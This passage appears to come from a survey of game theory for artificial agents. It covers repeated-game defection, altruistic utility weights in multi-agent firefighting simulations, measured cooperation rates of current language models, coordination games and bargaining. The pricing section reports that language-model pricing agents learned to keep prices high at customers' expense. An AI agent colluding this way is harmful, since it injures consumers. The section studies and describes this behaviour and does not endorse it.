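Hardware limits alone will hardly ever prevent an artificial agent from defecting in the last round, because counting rounds takes very little memory. Counting ten rounds takes 4 bits, and counting a million takes 20. Even the exponential limit is small when measured in bits, because 2^(cN) states need only cN bits. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it could record every move its partner made in a game of 67 million rounds.

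A designer could cap an agent's computation, but each designer gains by being the only one to exceed the cap. Cooperation in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's simulation depended on restrictions of this sort. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, points out that Axelrod's limits on the available strategies left no equilibrium of pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the original game's equilibria, defectors eventually eliminated cooperation, though partial cooperation could last a long time first.

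The more elaborate equilibria are also fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that they work by using up the machine's capacity with a complicated pattern, and that this pattern breaks down if noise corrupts a move. Halpern and Pass doubt that such complex strategies can explain why people cooperate.

*Bounded Rationality and Social Cognition* makes a different objection, that these players can't distinguish between types of opponent or game. This is a serious weakness in a model of people, who treat a friend and a stranger differently from the first move. An automaton can react to how its partner plays, but it has no input for who the partner is. A software agent can easily have such an input, like an account name or a record of past dealings, so for artificial agents the objection is more a reason to enrich the model than to reject the idea of limited memory.

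Limits on computation can prevent cooperation too. A one-state machine can't retaliate, and Rubinstein's players discard the states they would need to do so. Agents may also be unable to find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. Although the folk theorem shows that repeated games have many equilibria, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that finding even an approximate one is intractable in infinitely repeated games with three players, unless randomised programs can quickly solve every problem in PPAD.

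So less capable agents do not, in general, cooperate better. The more useful result for designers is that cooperation unravels only under very exact conditions. The players must be able to keep count of the rounds without penalty, know which round is the last, and have common knowledge of one another's rationality. Relaxing any one of these conditions can be enough to allow long cooperation, although usually as one equilibrium among several.

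The condition about the last round is probably the easiest to relax, because whoever sets the rules can do it without changing the agents. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Doubt about rationality may arise on its own wherever sophisticated agents deal with strangers, because some of those strangers are simple programs that treat others as others treat them. An agent in such a population can benefit from being mistaken for one of these programs, and would lose that advantage by proving that it was a perfect maximiser.

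## Should an agent give weight to the welfare of others?

The players in the previous section wanted only their own payoffs, and cooperated when doing so increased those payoffs. A designer can also change what agents want. In the panel report by Binmore and colleagues, Castelfranchi described two ways to get an independent agent to serve its group. One is to reward or penalise its actions without changing its motives, as a pollution tax does for a factory owner who wants only profit. The other is to give the agent social motives, such as sympathy or loyalty to a group, by design or through learning. An agent with such motives may accept a loss for the group's sake. Castelfranchi noted that human societies use both methods, and he wanted researchers to test which works better in which domain.

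Binmore, answering the same question, objected that a workable society can't rely on people being saints, because people respond to their incentives. But the designer of an artificial agent chooses its motives and can make it selfless. The objection still applies when agents have different designers, each of whom might gain by building an agent that takes help and gives none. James Doran, a computer scientist on the same panel, thought the answer depended on what we are trying to achieve and on who "we" are. Robots that collect pucks together are in a very different situation from people trying to live happily. Built-in social motives are therefore easiest to justify when one owner runs all the agents and wants the best total result.

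### Weighing one agent's loss against another's gain

Jennings and Campos (1997), in *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents*, proposed a "social level" of description above Newell's knowledge level. Under Newell's rule, a single agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Under the social counterpart, which Jennings and Campos called the principle of social rationality, a member of a responsible society may select an action if the joint benefit to itself and the society is greater than the joint loss (quoted in David, Sichman and Coelho, 1999, *On being responsible*). In tests, Jennings and Campos found that such agents did well individually and produced good results for the whole system.

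The word "may" leaves a lot open, since several actions can pass the test and the principle doesn't rank them. Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, gave the agent something to maximise instead. Agent i scores each action a by

W_i(a) = λ_self u_i(a) + λ_soc Σ_{k≠i} u_k(a),

where u_i is its own utility, the sum adds up the utilities of all the other agents, and the two λ's are weights.

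Suppose that lending a bulldozer lowers an agent's welfare by 4 and raises the borrower's by 10, and that refusing changes neither. If the agent gives each a weight of 0.5, lending scores 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 10 = 3, so it lends. If it gives its own welfare a weight of 0.75 and the borrower's 0.25, lending scores −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, so it refuses. If the weights add up to 1, the agent lends whenever the weight on its own welfare is below 5/7.

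An agent that gives everyone's welfare equal weight, including its own, chooses whatever gives the group the highest total. An agent with a weight of 0.25 on itself and 0.75 on each of the others counts each of them three times as much as itself. It would lend the bulldozer even if it lost 10 and the borrower gained only 4, because 0.25 × (−10) + 0.75 × 4 = 0.5, although the two together would be 6 worse off.

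Hogg and Jennings took the function from the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the preferences we use to judge outcomes for the group satisfy them too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and a weighted sum doesn't account for how evenly losses are spread. If one plan burns 30 hectares in a single region and another burns 11 in each of three regions, equal weights favour the first plan, because it burns 30 hectares in total instead of 33. Hogg and Jennings acknowledge that social welfare functions lead to Pareto-efficient choices but can be unfair.

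Giving a small weight to the welfare of others may not change what an agent does. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, let λ be the weight a player gives its own points and 1 − λ the weight it gives the other player's. Against a cooperator, cooperating has a weighted score of 3 and defecting has 5λ. Against a defector, cooperating has 5(1 − λ) and defecting has 1. The player therefore always cooperates if λ is below 0.6 and always defects if λ is above 0.8. Between those values, it does best by doing the opposite of what the other player does.

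Concern for others doesn't solve every problem of interaction, either. Two selfless delivery robots that have to meet without communicating would each prefer the other's favourite place, so they would face the selfish robots' problem with the preferences swapped. Two robots that gave equal weight to their own and each other's welfare would value meeting at either place at 1.5, and each would still have to guess where the other was going.

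### Firefighting

Hogg and Jennings tested five weightings in Phoenix, a simulation of forest fires in a park. Six agents called firebosses each protected one region with bulldozers, which they could lend to one another. A fireboss's utility was higher when it lost less land, and the system's utility was higher when the whole park lost less. Asking for a loan and waiting for the bulldozers to arrive took time, and the other fireboss might refuse.

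| Attitude | Weight on itself | Weight on others |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 |
| Mostly selfish | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mostly social | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Selfless | 0 | 1 |

Selfish firebosses asked for loans but never made them, while selfless ones granted every request they could and hardly ever asked. Each fireboss had one, two or three bulldozers, and a single fire required at most three. Hogg and Jennings averaged the results for each setting over 12 randomly generated runs of two to six fires each. The results were similar when they varied how fast the firebosses made decisions.

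When all six firebosses had the same attitude, the balanced ones saved the most land for the park as a whole. The mostly social ones also generally did well by this measure. Selfless ones did worse because they missed chances to borrow idle bulldozers, but they still did better than the two selfish types. When each fireboss had three bulldozers, attitude made less difference because a fireboss seldom needed help.

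The balanced firebosses' success is roughly what the formula implies, because only they were maximising the quantity Hogg and Jennings used to judge the system. It was less predictable that agents would get the benefit in practice, when they had only rough estimates of one another's utilities and could lose time.

The selfish firebosses did badly partly because they wasted time asking for help from others who never gave any. Selfishness may not be the only cause of this. A perfect maximiser surrounded by agents that never lend would stop asking. If it expected to meet them again, it might also agree to exchange loans, which is consistent with the folk theorem.

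Hogg and Jennings were surprised that mostly social firebosses did very badly as individuals when bulldozers were scarce. They argue that scarcity made an extra bulldozer so valuable that firebosses asked for one anyway, and that the others refused because they would lose too much by lending. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the weights, which should make a mostly social agent slower to ask and quicker to lend than a balanced one. The park's loss is also the sum of the six firebosses' losses, so an attitude shared by all six can't be bad for the average fireboss and good for the park. The individual results came from one sample fireboss, which may not have been typical. The finding that too much concern for others hurts the agent therefore needs more support than this experiment provides.

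Hogg and Jennings then mixed attitudes, making 25%, 50% or 75% of the firebosses selfish. As the selfish share rose, balanced and selfless firebosses both lost more land, but the selfless ones' results worsened faster. A balanced fireboss has some protection because it refuses to lend a bulldozer when it has more to gain from keeping it. Adding a few selfish firebosses to a selfless society improved results for the park as a whole, because they asked for bulldozers that would otherwise have stood idle and the selfless firebosses lent them. With more selfish firebosses, there were fewer willing lenders, and the park's results worsened again.

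### Deciding how social to be

A fireboss with fixed weights may spend time working out the effects on all its neighbours while a fire spreads. Hogg and Jennings added a metareasoning controller, which decides how much of this reasoning to do. Its inputs are the number of bulldozers available, conditions such as the wind, the seriousness of the fire, and the requests the fireboss has already made about that fire. The controller sets the social weight and chooses which neighbours to ask and which to include in the sum of utilities. It might include all five neighbours for a small fire but only one or two for a dangerous one.

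Hogg and Jennings compared firebosses that had the controller with balanced and selfish ones, the best and worst of the fixed types. The controller improved both individual and system results at every level of resources, and in some settings the individual improvement was almost 50%. But it changed the weights, the choice of neighbours to ask and the amount of calculation at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Hogg and Jennings attribute some of the gain to the time saved, which would mean that the firebosses did better partly because they sometimes thought less about one another.

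In the last stage, each fireboss learned which neighbours were worth asking. It kept a value for each neighbour and adjusted that value after every request, according to how much land the request had saved. A learning rate controlled how much one request changed the value. If a neighbour had a value of 8 and refused a request, a learning rate of 0.5 would reduce its value to 4. A "temperature" setting, like the one for language models, controlled how often the fireboss tried neighbours with lower values.

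Learning improved the results further, and faster learning helped most when each fireboss had only one bulldozer. A moderate amount of experimenting helped slightly, but more did harm because firebosses often asked distant neighbours whose bulldozers arrived after the fire had grown. A single learning fireboss among selfish ones did much worse than one in a park full of learners, because it could find out that nobody would lend but could do nothing about it.

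### When does helping pay?

Several other experiments tested agents that help others. *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents* (Kalenka and Jennings, 1999) studied agents unloading lorries at a warehouse, and proposed a decision rule intended to serve both the individual agent and the whole system. Kalenka and Jennings (2002) described a range of attitudes from purely self-interested to purely altruistic, and allowed an agent to consider the benefit to a particular subgroup as well as to everyone. For example, a warehouse robot could favour robots from its own company.

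*Benevolent Agents* (Mohamed and Huhns, 1998) opens with the example of a mattress lying in the road. Each driver who steers around it loses a little time. A driver who stops to move it loses more but saves time for everyone behind. In the paper's simulation, agents carried boxes across a grid to a drop-off point. Ordinary agents went around any box in their way, while benevolent ones stopped to move it. In one layout, benevolence reduced the average number of moves from 577 to 435. In another, with 21 boxes and only three agents, the average rose from 219 to 245, perhaps because few agents came along later to use the cleared path. There were only three runs for each type of agent, so the second difference could be due to chance.

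*Socially Conscious Decision-Making* (Glass and Grosz, 2003) tested a combination of Castelfranchi's two methods, outside incentives and built-in motives. Agents on a team had assigned tasks, and sometimes received outside offers that they could accept only by abandoning one of those tasks. An agent that accepted an offer bore its share of the team's loss and received less valuable tasks in later weeks, which gave agents an outside incentive to refuse. Each agent also had a built-in motive to refuse, because it got utility from "brownie points" for honouring its commitments.

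Suppose a team of eight has tasks worth 10 each to the agents assigned to them, every agent has an outside offer of 12, and the team loses 8, shared equally, for each abandoned task. If we ignore later weeks, an agent that takes its offer gains 2 and loses 1, a net gain of 1. But if all eight take their offers, each gains 2 and loses 8. Brownie points worth more than 1 would prevent this. Glass and Grosz found that, in certain circumstances, moderate concern for the team gave better results than extreme concern. One likely reason is that an agent that never abandons a task also turns down outside jobs that are worth more than the team would lose.

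### Whose utility, and on what scale?

The formula requires an agent to know the others' utilities and add them to its own, although von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no absolute size. If we divide all the borrower's utilities by three, they represent the same preferences, but its gain from the bulldozer falls from 10 to 3.3. A lender with equal weights then scores lending at −0.3 and refuses.

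Hogg and Jennings addressed the first difficulty by having each agent estimate the others' utilities from its dealings with them. *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, an earlier account of the same experiments, includes these estimates in the formula. Hogg and Jennings addressed the second difficulty by assuming that the firebosses' utilities were comparable, which is reasonable when utility means land saved and everyone measures land in the same way. They conceded that nobody had a complete solution for software agents in general, but thought designers could make workable assumptions. Agents with different owners pose a further problem, because a borrower that would gain only 2 has a reason to report a gain of 10.

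In *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008) objected to imposing any social welfare function on agents from outside. They proposed instead that an agent's preferences can depend on what another agent prefers. In their example, one agent chooses the model of a car and another chooses its colour. Each agent's preferences are numbers that add up to 1 and combine as probabilities do. Suppose the second agent gives red 0.7 and green 0.3, and the first gives a convertible 0.8 if the second wants red and 0.3 if the second wants green. The first agent's overall value for the convertible is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, so it prefers the convertible to a saloon, which gets 0.35. If the second agent gave red 0.3 and green 0.7, the convertible would get 0.45 and the first agent would prefer the saloon.

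Unlike a fixed weight, this accounts for how people's wants often depend on what their companions want. But the problem of comparison remains, because requiring every agent's numbers to add up to 1 is itself a decision to put them all on one scale.

Computation is a separate difficulty. Hogg and Jennings thought that calculating everyone's utility was feasible with tens of agents but usually prohibitive with hundreds or thousands. Their answer was to let the controller leave some agents out, though they hadn't settled how it should decide which ones matter. David and colleagues preferred to avoid the calculation by having agents adopt one another's goals. They argued that it is easier to see that an action will help another agent reach a goal than to find the action that maximises that agent's utility. One of their rules lets an agent adopt another's goal if it knows that one of its own actions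 will achieve that goal. But they assumed in setting out their rules that the agents' goals don't conflict. A fireboss with a fire of its own can't decide whether the neighbour's fire matters more just from knowing that the neighbour wants it put out.

### Exploitation

Binmore's worry about saints is most serious when a social agent meets a selfish one repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that weights both players' payoffs equally always cooperates, so a selfish partner defects and gets 5 a round while the agent gets 0. By its own utility function, the agent scores 2.5 a round, more than the 1 it would score from mutual defection. But its owner receives the 0 and will probably want a different agent.

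Agents that help others can protect themselves from exploitation by choosing whom to help. In *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance*, Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo (1996) simulated social agents alongside various kinds of exploiter. Mohamed and Huhns attribute the danger to the social agents less to the exploiters than to the lack of any filter against them. They also describe work by the computer scientist Sandip Sen, whose agents helped only those that had helped them before or could help them later. In the long run, these agents did better individually than selfish ones.

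The learning firebosses had a partial filter of this kind, because they learned whose utilities to include in the sum as well as whom to ask. But an agent that gives weight only to those who help it is close to practising reciprocity, which a self-interested agent may also do if it expects to meet the others again. An agent's behaviour may therefore depend less on its social motives as it becomes better protected against exploitation.

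### Still a utility function

W is itself a utility function, and the second of Harsanyi's conditions requires it to satisfy the usual axioms. Hogg and Jennings accepted that game theory allows altruistic payoffs, but they objected to putting all the social considerations into a single function, because that hides how and why the agent reaches its decisions. With separate terms, a designer can see why a fireboss refused a loan, and a controller can change the social weight or drop a neighbour from the sum.

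Social rationality therefore replaces self-interest, but agents still maximise utility. It keeps the classical model's difficulties with computation and also requires agents to estimate what others want. David and colleagues thought this a poor basis for a social level that was meant to omit the details of how agents reason. In a later version of the social level, Jennings (2000) described groups through their roles and rules, and used "organisational rationality" to mean how far, and in what circumstances, agents meet their obligations. That version also covers when an agent may break a commitment and how it should make up for doing so, neither of which follows from a pair of weights.

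### Training agents to give weight to others

Later researchers looked for ways to let agents adjust their own concern for others. Deshmukh and Srinivasa (2022), in *Computational Transcendence*, gave agents an elastic "sense of self" that each agent modifies on rational grounds. In games where the players act separately, these agents chose collective welfare over individual benefit without outside rewards or constraints.

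Buchanan and Foster's method for training Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen attitude to risk might also work for training a language model to give weight to the welfare of others. The method needs only a target utility function, and W could be the target. If one unit of W corresponds to one logit, then at a temperature of 1 a model trained towards equal weights should lend the bulldozer about 95% of the time, and one trained towards weights of 0.75 and 0.25 should lend it about 38% of the time.

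A developer would have to check that the trained weight on others' welfare carried over to other situations and wordings. In Chen and colleagues' tests, changes in wording disrupted GPT-3.5's sharing choices. The weight might also affect only explicit choices, as the fitted utilities seemed to do in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. For example, a model might reliably choose to lend a bulldozer but make no extra effort to deliver it on time.

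## Do today's AI agents play games as theory predicts?

A language model has some tendency to cooperate or defect after training, even if its developer never chose one. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measured this tendency in 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 standard games in 51,906 trials and made about 827,000 decisions. They competed and coordinated similarly, roughly in line with theory, but differed enormously in how much they cooperated.

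### Similar competitors, dissimilar partners

Each prompt explained the rules in words, listed the earlier rounds and asked for a choice. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, so a model couldn't choose "cooperate" just because the word sounded nice. Sixteen mostly cheap models played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents such as tit for tat, with five trials of each pairing in each game. Nine frontier models, which cost far more to run, played only the scripted opponents, with one trial each.

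In matching pennies, the models came close to the equilibrium of showing each side half the time. In auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, they bid roughly what the prize was worth to them, which is the best strategy. Affonso describes this as convergence on rational play. The evidence is a low coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average. It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for "strategic depth", which tests how many steps ahead a player reasons. But a low coefficient only shows that the models scored similarly, and their scores for strategic depth still ranged from 0.54 to 0.90.

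The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but the models' rates pool ten games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In another of the games, players decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, and it isn't obvious what cooperating means there. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for six of the models.

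| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After opponent cooperates | After opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
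| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Affonso found that a model's developer predicted the model's cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four frontier models all scored between 69% and 71.5%, while OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variation between models, calculated from the published averages. But randomly sorting the 25 models into groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, so the developer effect is smaller than the 40% figure suggests.

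The choice of opponents also exaggerates some differences between models. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated only 39.8% of the time, but it played models that mostly defected, while Opus 4.6 played only scripts. In rounds where the model could respond to an earlier move, its opponent had just cooperated about 72% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 50% for Haiku. Opponents explain only part of the gap, because Haiku cooperated less often than Opus 4.6 even when its opponent had just cooperated (68.5% against 92.8%).

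Cooperation fell across three generations of OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% in GPT-4o to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 and 6.3% in GPT-5. It rose across three generations of Google's Flash models, from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. Neither trend held for every model, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%. Still, a company that upgraded its purchasing agent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini could find that the agent negotiates very differently with the same instructions.

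### The last of ten rounds

Affonso's prompts stated the number of rounds, so backward induction predicts defection throughout. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treated sustained cooperation, at rates of 0.89 to 0.95, as a departure from backward induction. The second version withdrew that interpretation because nobody had told the models which round was the last.

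In Affonso's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56% to 59% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and no tenth rounds. GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time from the start. Some models fit none of these patterns. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 61% to 32% in the last round.

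It isn't obvious which of these models plays most like the textbook agent. GPT-5 Nano plays the equilibrium strategy, as theory says rational players do among themselves. But with the standard payoffs, that strategy would earn only 14 points in ten rounds against tit for tat, while cooperating nine times and then defecting would earn 32. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour is closer to the second strategy, so it does better against an opponent that returns cooperation. Affonso compares its behaviour to the reputation-building equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues.

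The 57% figure for the Claude models is an average over all their opponents, including scripts that always defect. If about 59% of Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the second-to-last round, it would reach 57% by treating the last round like any other. It may therefore have cooperated in the last round with nearly every partner that was still cooperating.

This could mean that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and their written reasoning does refer to fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. Or they may fail to reason ahead. Affonso favours the first reading but accepts that the experiment can't rule out the second. Failing to reason ahead would be a simple mistake here, because defecting in the last round requires only noticing that no rounds follow, not backward induction. The models may also reciprocate out of habit, without weighing the consequences. Their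 choices don't fit well with a fixed weight on the other player's points, because with the standard payoffs any weight large enough to explain this cooperation would also make them cooperate with defectors, which Opus 4.6 hardly ever did.

One way to make progress would be to tell the models which goal to pursue. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but didn't do so at scale.

### Paying when nothing is at stake

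Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, varied the goal in a game called the collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the final total is below 120, all the players lose everything they have kept with probability p. If everyone pays a fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each expects to keep 40(1 − p). The group therefore does best to pay nothing when p is below 1/2 and exactly 120 when p is above 1/2. When p is zero, paying reduces the player's own earnings and benefits nobody.

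Five models played 3,950 games. When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models paid about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. In an earlier experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Even at zero risk, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna paid at least 18 units, which concern for others can't explain because the payments benefited nobody.

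The original prompt included the statement that the group "must" reach its target, but no statement of what a player should aim for. Neutral wording alone made little difference at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues then added to the prompt that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average number of units paid per player.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
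|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite could evidently work out that paying was pointless at zero risk, and they acted on this once they were given a selfish goal. Some apparent irrationality in such experiments may therefore come from leaving the goal unstated. This might also explain why the Claude models cooperated in the last round of Affonso's game, but only a test in that game could show it.

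The goal didn't make most models weigh the size of the risk. When asked separately under the original prompt, Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the option with the higher average payoff. Their answers changed with the risk, but their payments did not. Strong risk aversion could explain this, because a cautious player might pay 20 to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything. It can't explain payments made after the target had become unreachable. With scripted partners who never paid, Qwen paid another 12 units on average after that point, and Grok another 11. The prompt didn't display the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of these payments.

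A model's success with copies of itself was also a poor predictor of its success with other models. Six copies of Gemini Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had contributed nothing extra to cover the gap.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

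*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds and decided how many to contribute to a common project. The project multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. In a group of seven, a player who contributes one token gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Yet if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. Before each round, players chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option.

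Contributions of five tokens or fewer counted as free-riding. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini did this in 69% of its decisions and o1-preview in 51%, while four models without special training in reasoning never did. The most generous of these four, Llama-3.3-70B, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in the original version of the experiment. But people mostly punished one another, while the language models mostly gave rewards. Including the extra tokens provided for rewards and punishments, o1-mini's groups earned about 40 tokens per player per round, and Llama's earned about 47.

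Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring cooperation, and their results support this. It is less clear that reasoning causes free-riding. A later reasoning model, o3-mini, free-rode 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at medium and 30% of the time at high. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run. In Affonso's experiment, turning reasoning on lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation only from 39.8% to 39.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5% to 26.5%. The free-riding may have more to do with how OpenAI trained the o1 models than with reasoning in general.

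A model's generosity in one game is also a poor guide to its behaviour in others. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model in this public goods game, but it cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's ten games. In those games it was slightly more likely to cooperate after an opponent defected than after one cooperated, a pattern that fits no standard strategy.

### Agreeing without talking

Language models might share the kind of convention that the two delivery robots lacked. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 20 models in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. If two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such answers focal points because they stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

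Aharon and colleagues used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They put each question to each model 90 times, with the answers in three different orders. If m_j of n players choose answer j, the chance that two randomly chosen players agree is

Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Multiplying this by the number of possible answers gives a score of about 1 for random choices and more for better coordination.

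The models agreed with one another more often than people did when told simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate with another player, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose the structurally central answer and overlook cultural cues. When asked for the answer most culturally relevant to humans, they did as well as people or better.

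More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first answer on the list. Choosing the first answer doesn't help two players coordinate if they see the list in different orders.

A larger model did help the students it was paired with in a second game, where two players must decide without talking who gets each of several disks, and both are penalized for any disk they disagree on. Aharon and colleagues paired models with the recorded choices of students. GPT-oss-120B and the smaller GPT-oss-20B both earned about 28.5 on average, but the students averaged 32 with the larger model and only 19 with the smaller one.

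Maximising alone doesn't pick out a focal point, so success in these games comes from something that the classical theory leaves out.

### Pricing agents

For competing sellers, cooperation means keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn to do this without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much profit each action will bring in the long run. They learned to punish a price cut temporarily, then gradually return to high prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, had language-model agents sell identical goods to customers who always bought from the cheaper seller, so the equilibrium price in a single round was close to cost. When both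 agents saw the full history of each other's prices and set a new price every period, customers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. When both saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods, customers kept 95%. Further tests, in a market where the goods differed, suggested that what an agent could see mattered more than whether it chose one price or a range. High prices may be harder to sustain among dissimilar sellers, since *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that an impatient agent has more reason to undercut the others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence that petrol margins in Germany rose when both firms in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

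### Predicting a particular agent

These experiments count against using Wellman's "rationality abstraction" to predict how an untested agent will behave. Given the same payoffs, one model defects throughout, another waits until the last round, and another may never defect first. Changing a model's prompt or version can also change which of these it does. The experiments don't show that artificial agents in general are irrational. GPT-5 Nano defects much as textbook theory predicts, and GPT-5.6 Luna, once it has a goal, pays roughly what that goal requires.

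An alternative is to learn about agents one at a time. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) trained a program on bargaining and price negotiations between 13 language models. They then tested it on 91 agents that students had built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models, with different prompts and control code. Given a few of an agent's earlier games, the program predicted the agent's next offers, and whether it would accept an offer, more accurately than a large language model that was simply asked to make the same predictions. The method is most useful to someone who deals with the same agent repeatedly, because at a first meeting there are no earlier games to learn from.

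## How should agents with limited knowledge and computation bargain?

An agent bargaining with a stranger usually doesn't know what price the other side would accept. Economists began with an easier problem, in which both sides know everything relevant. Suppose two agents each write down how much of $100 they want. They receive their demands if these add up to no more than $100, and otherwise get nothing. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly $100 is a Nash equilibrium. Like the two robots choosing a meeting place, the agents need some further reason to settle on one division.

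### When both sides know everything

John Nash offered such a reason in 1950. He listed conditions for a reasonable agreement. It should be Pareto efficient, treat agents in identical positions alike, and not depend on the units of either agent's utility. It should also stay the same if the agents lose options they wouldn't have chosen anyway. Exactly one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the agreement with the largest value of

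(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where the u's are the agents' utilities from the agreement and the d's are their utilities if the talks fail.

If both agents' utilities are linear in money, they get $50 each, because 50 × 50 is the largest possible product. If the first agent could get $20 elsewhere, the product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), where x is that agent's share, and it is largest when x is $60. If instead the first agent could get nothing elsewhere and its utility is the square root of money, the product is √x × (100 − x), and it gets only about $33. Nash's rule therefore gives less to an agent that is more averse to risk.

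The rule doesn't require comparing the agents' utilities. In the earlier example, dividing the borrower's utilities by three reversed the decision to lend a bulldozer. Here it divides every product by three, so the best agreement stays the same. Applying the rule still requires knowing both utility functions and what each agent would get without a deal. An agent would gain $10 by falsely claiming to have a $20 offer elsewhere.

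Nash's solution specifies an outcome but no procedure for reaching it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, who later modelled players as automata, supplied one in 1982. The agents take turns to propose a division. If the other agent accepts, the game ends, and if it refuses, it makes the next proposal. Delay is costly, so a dollar in the next round is worth only d dollars now. Let x be the share that a proposer can secure. An agent that refuses will be the proposer in the next round, so refusing is worth dx to it. The present proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest, which gives x = 1 − dx, or

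x = 1/(1 + d).

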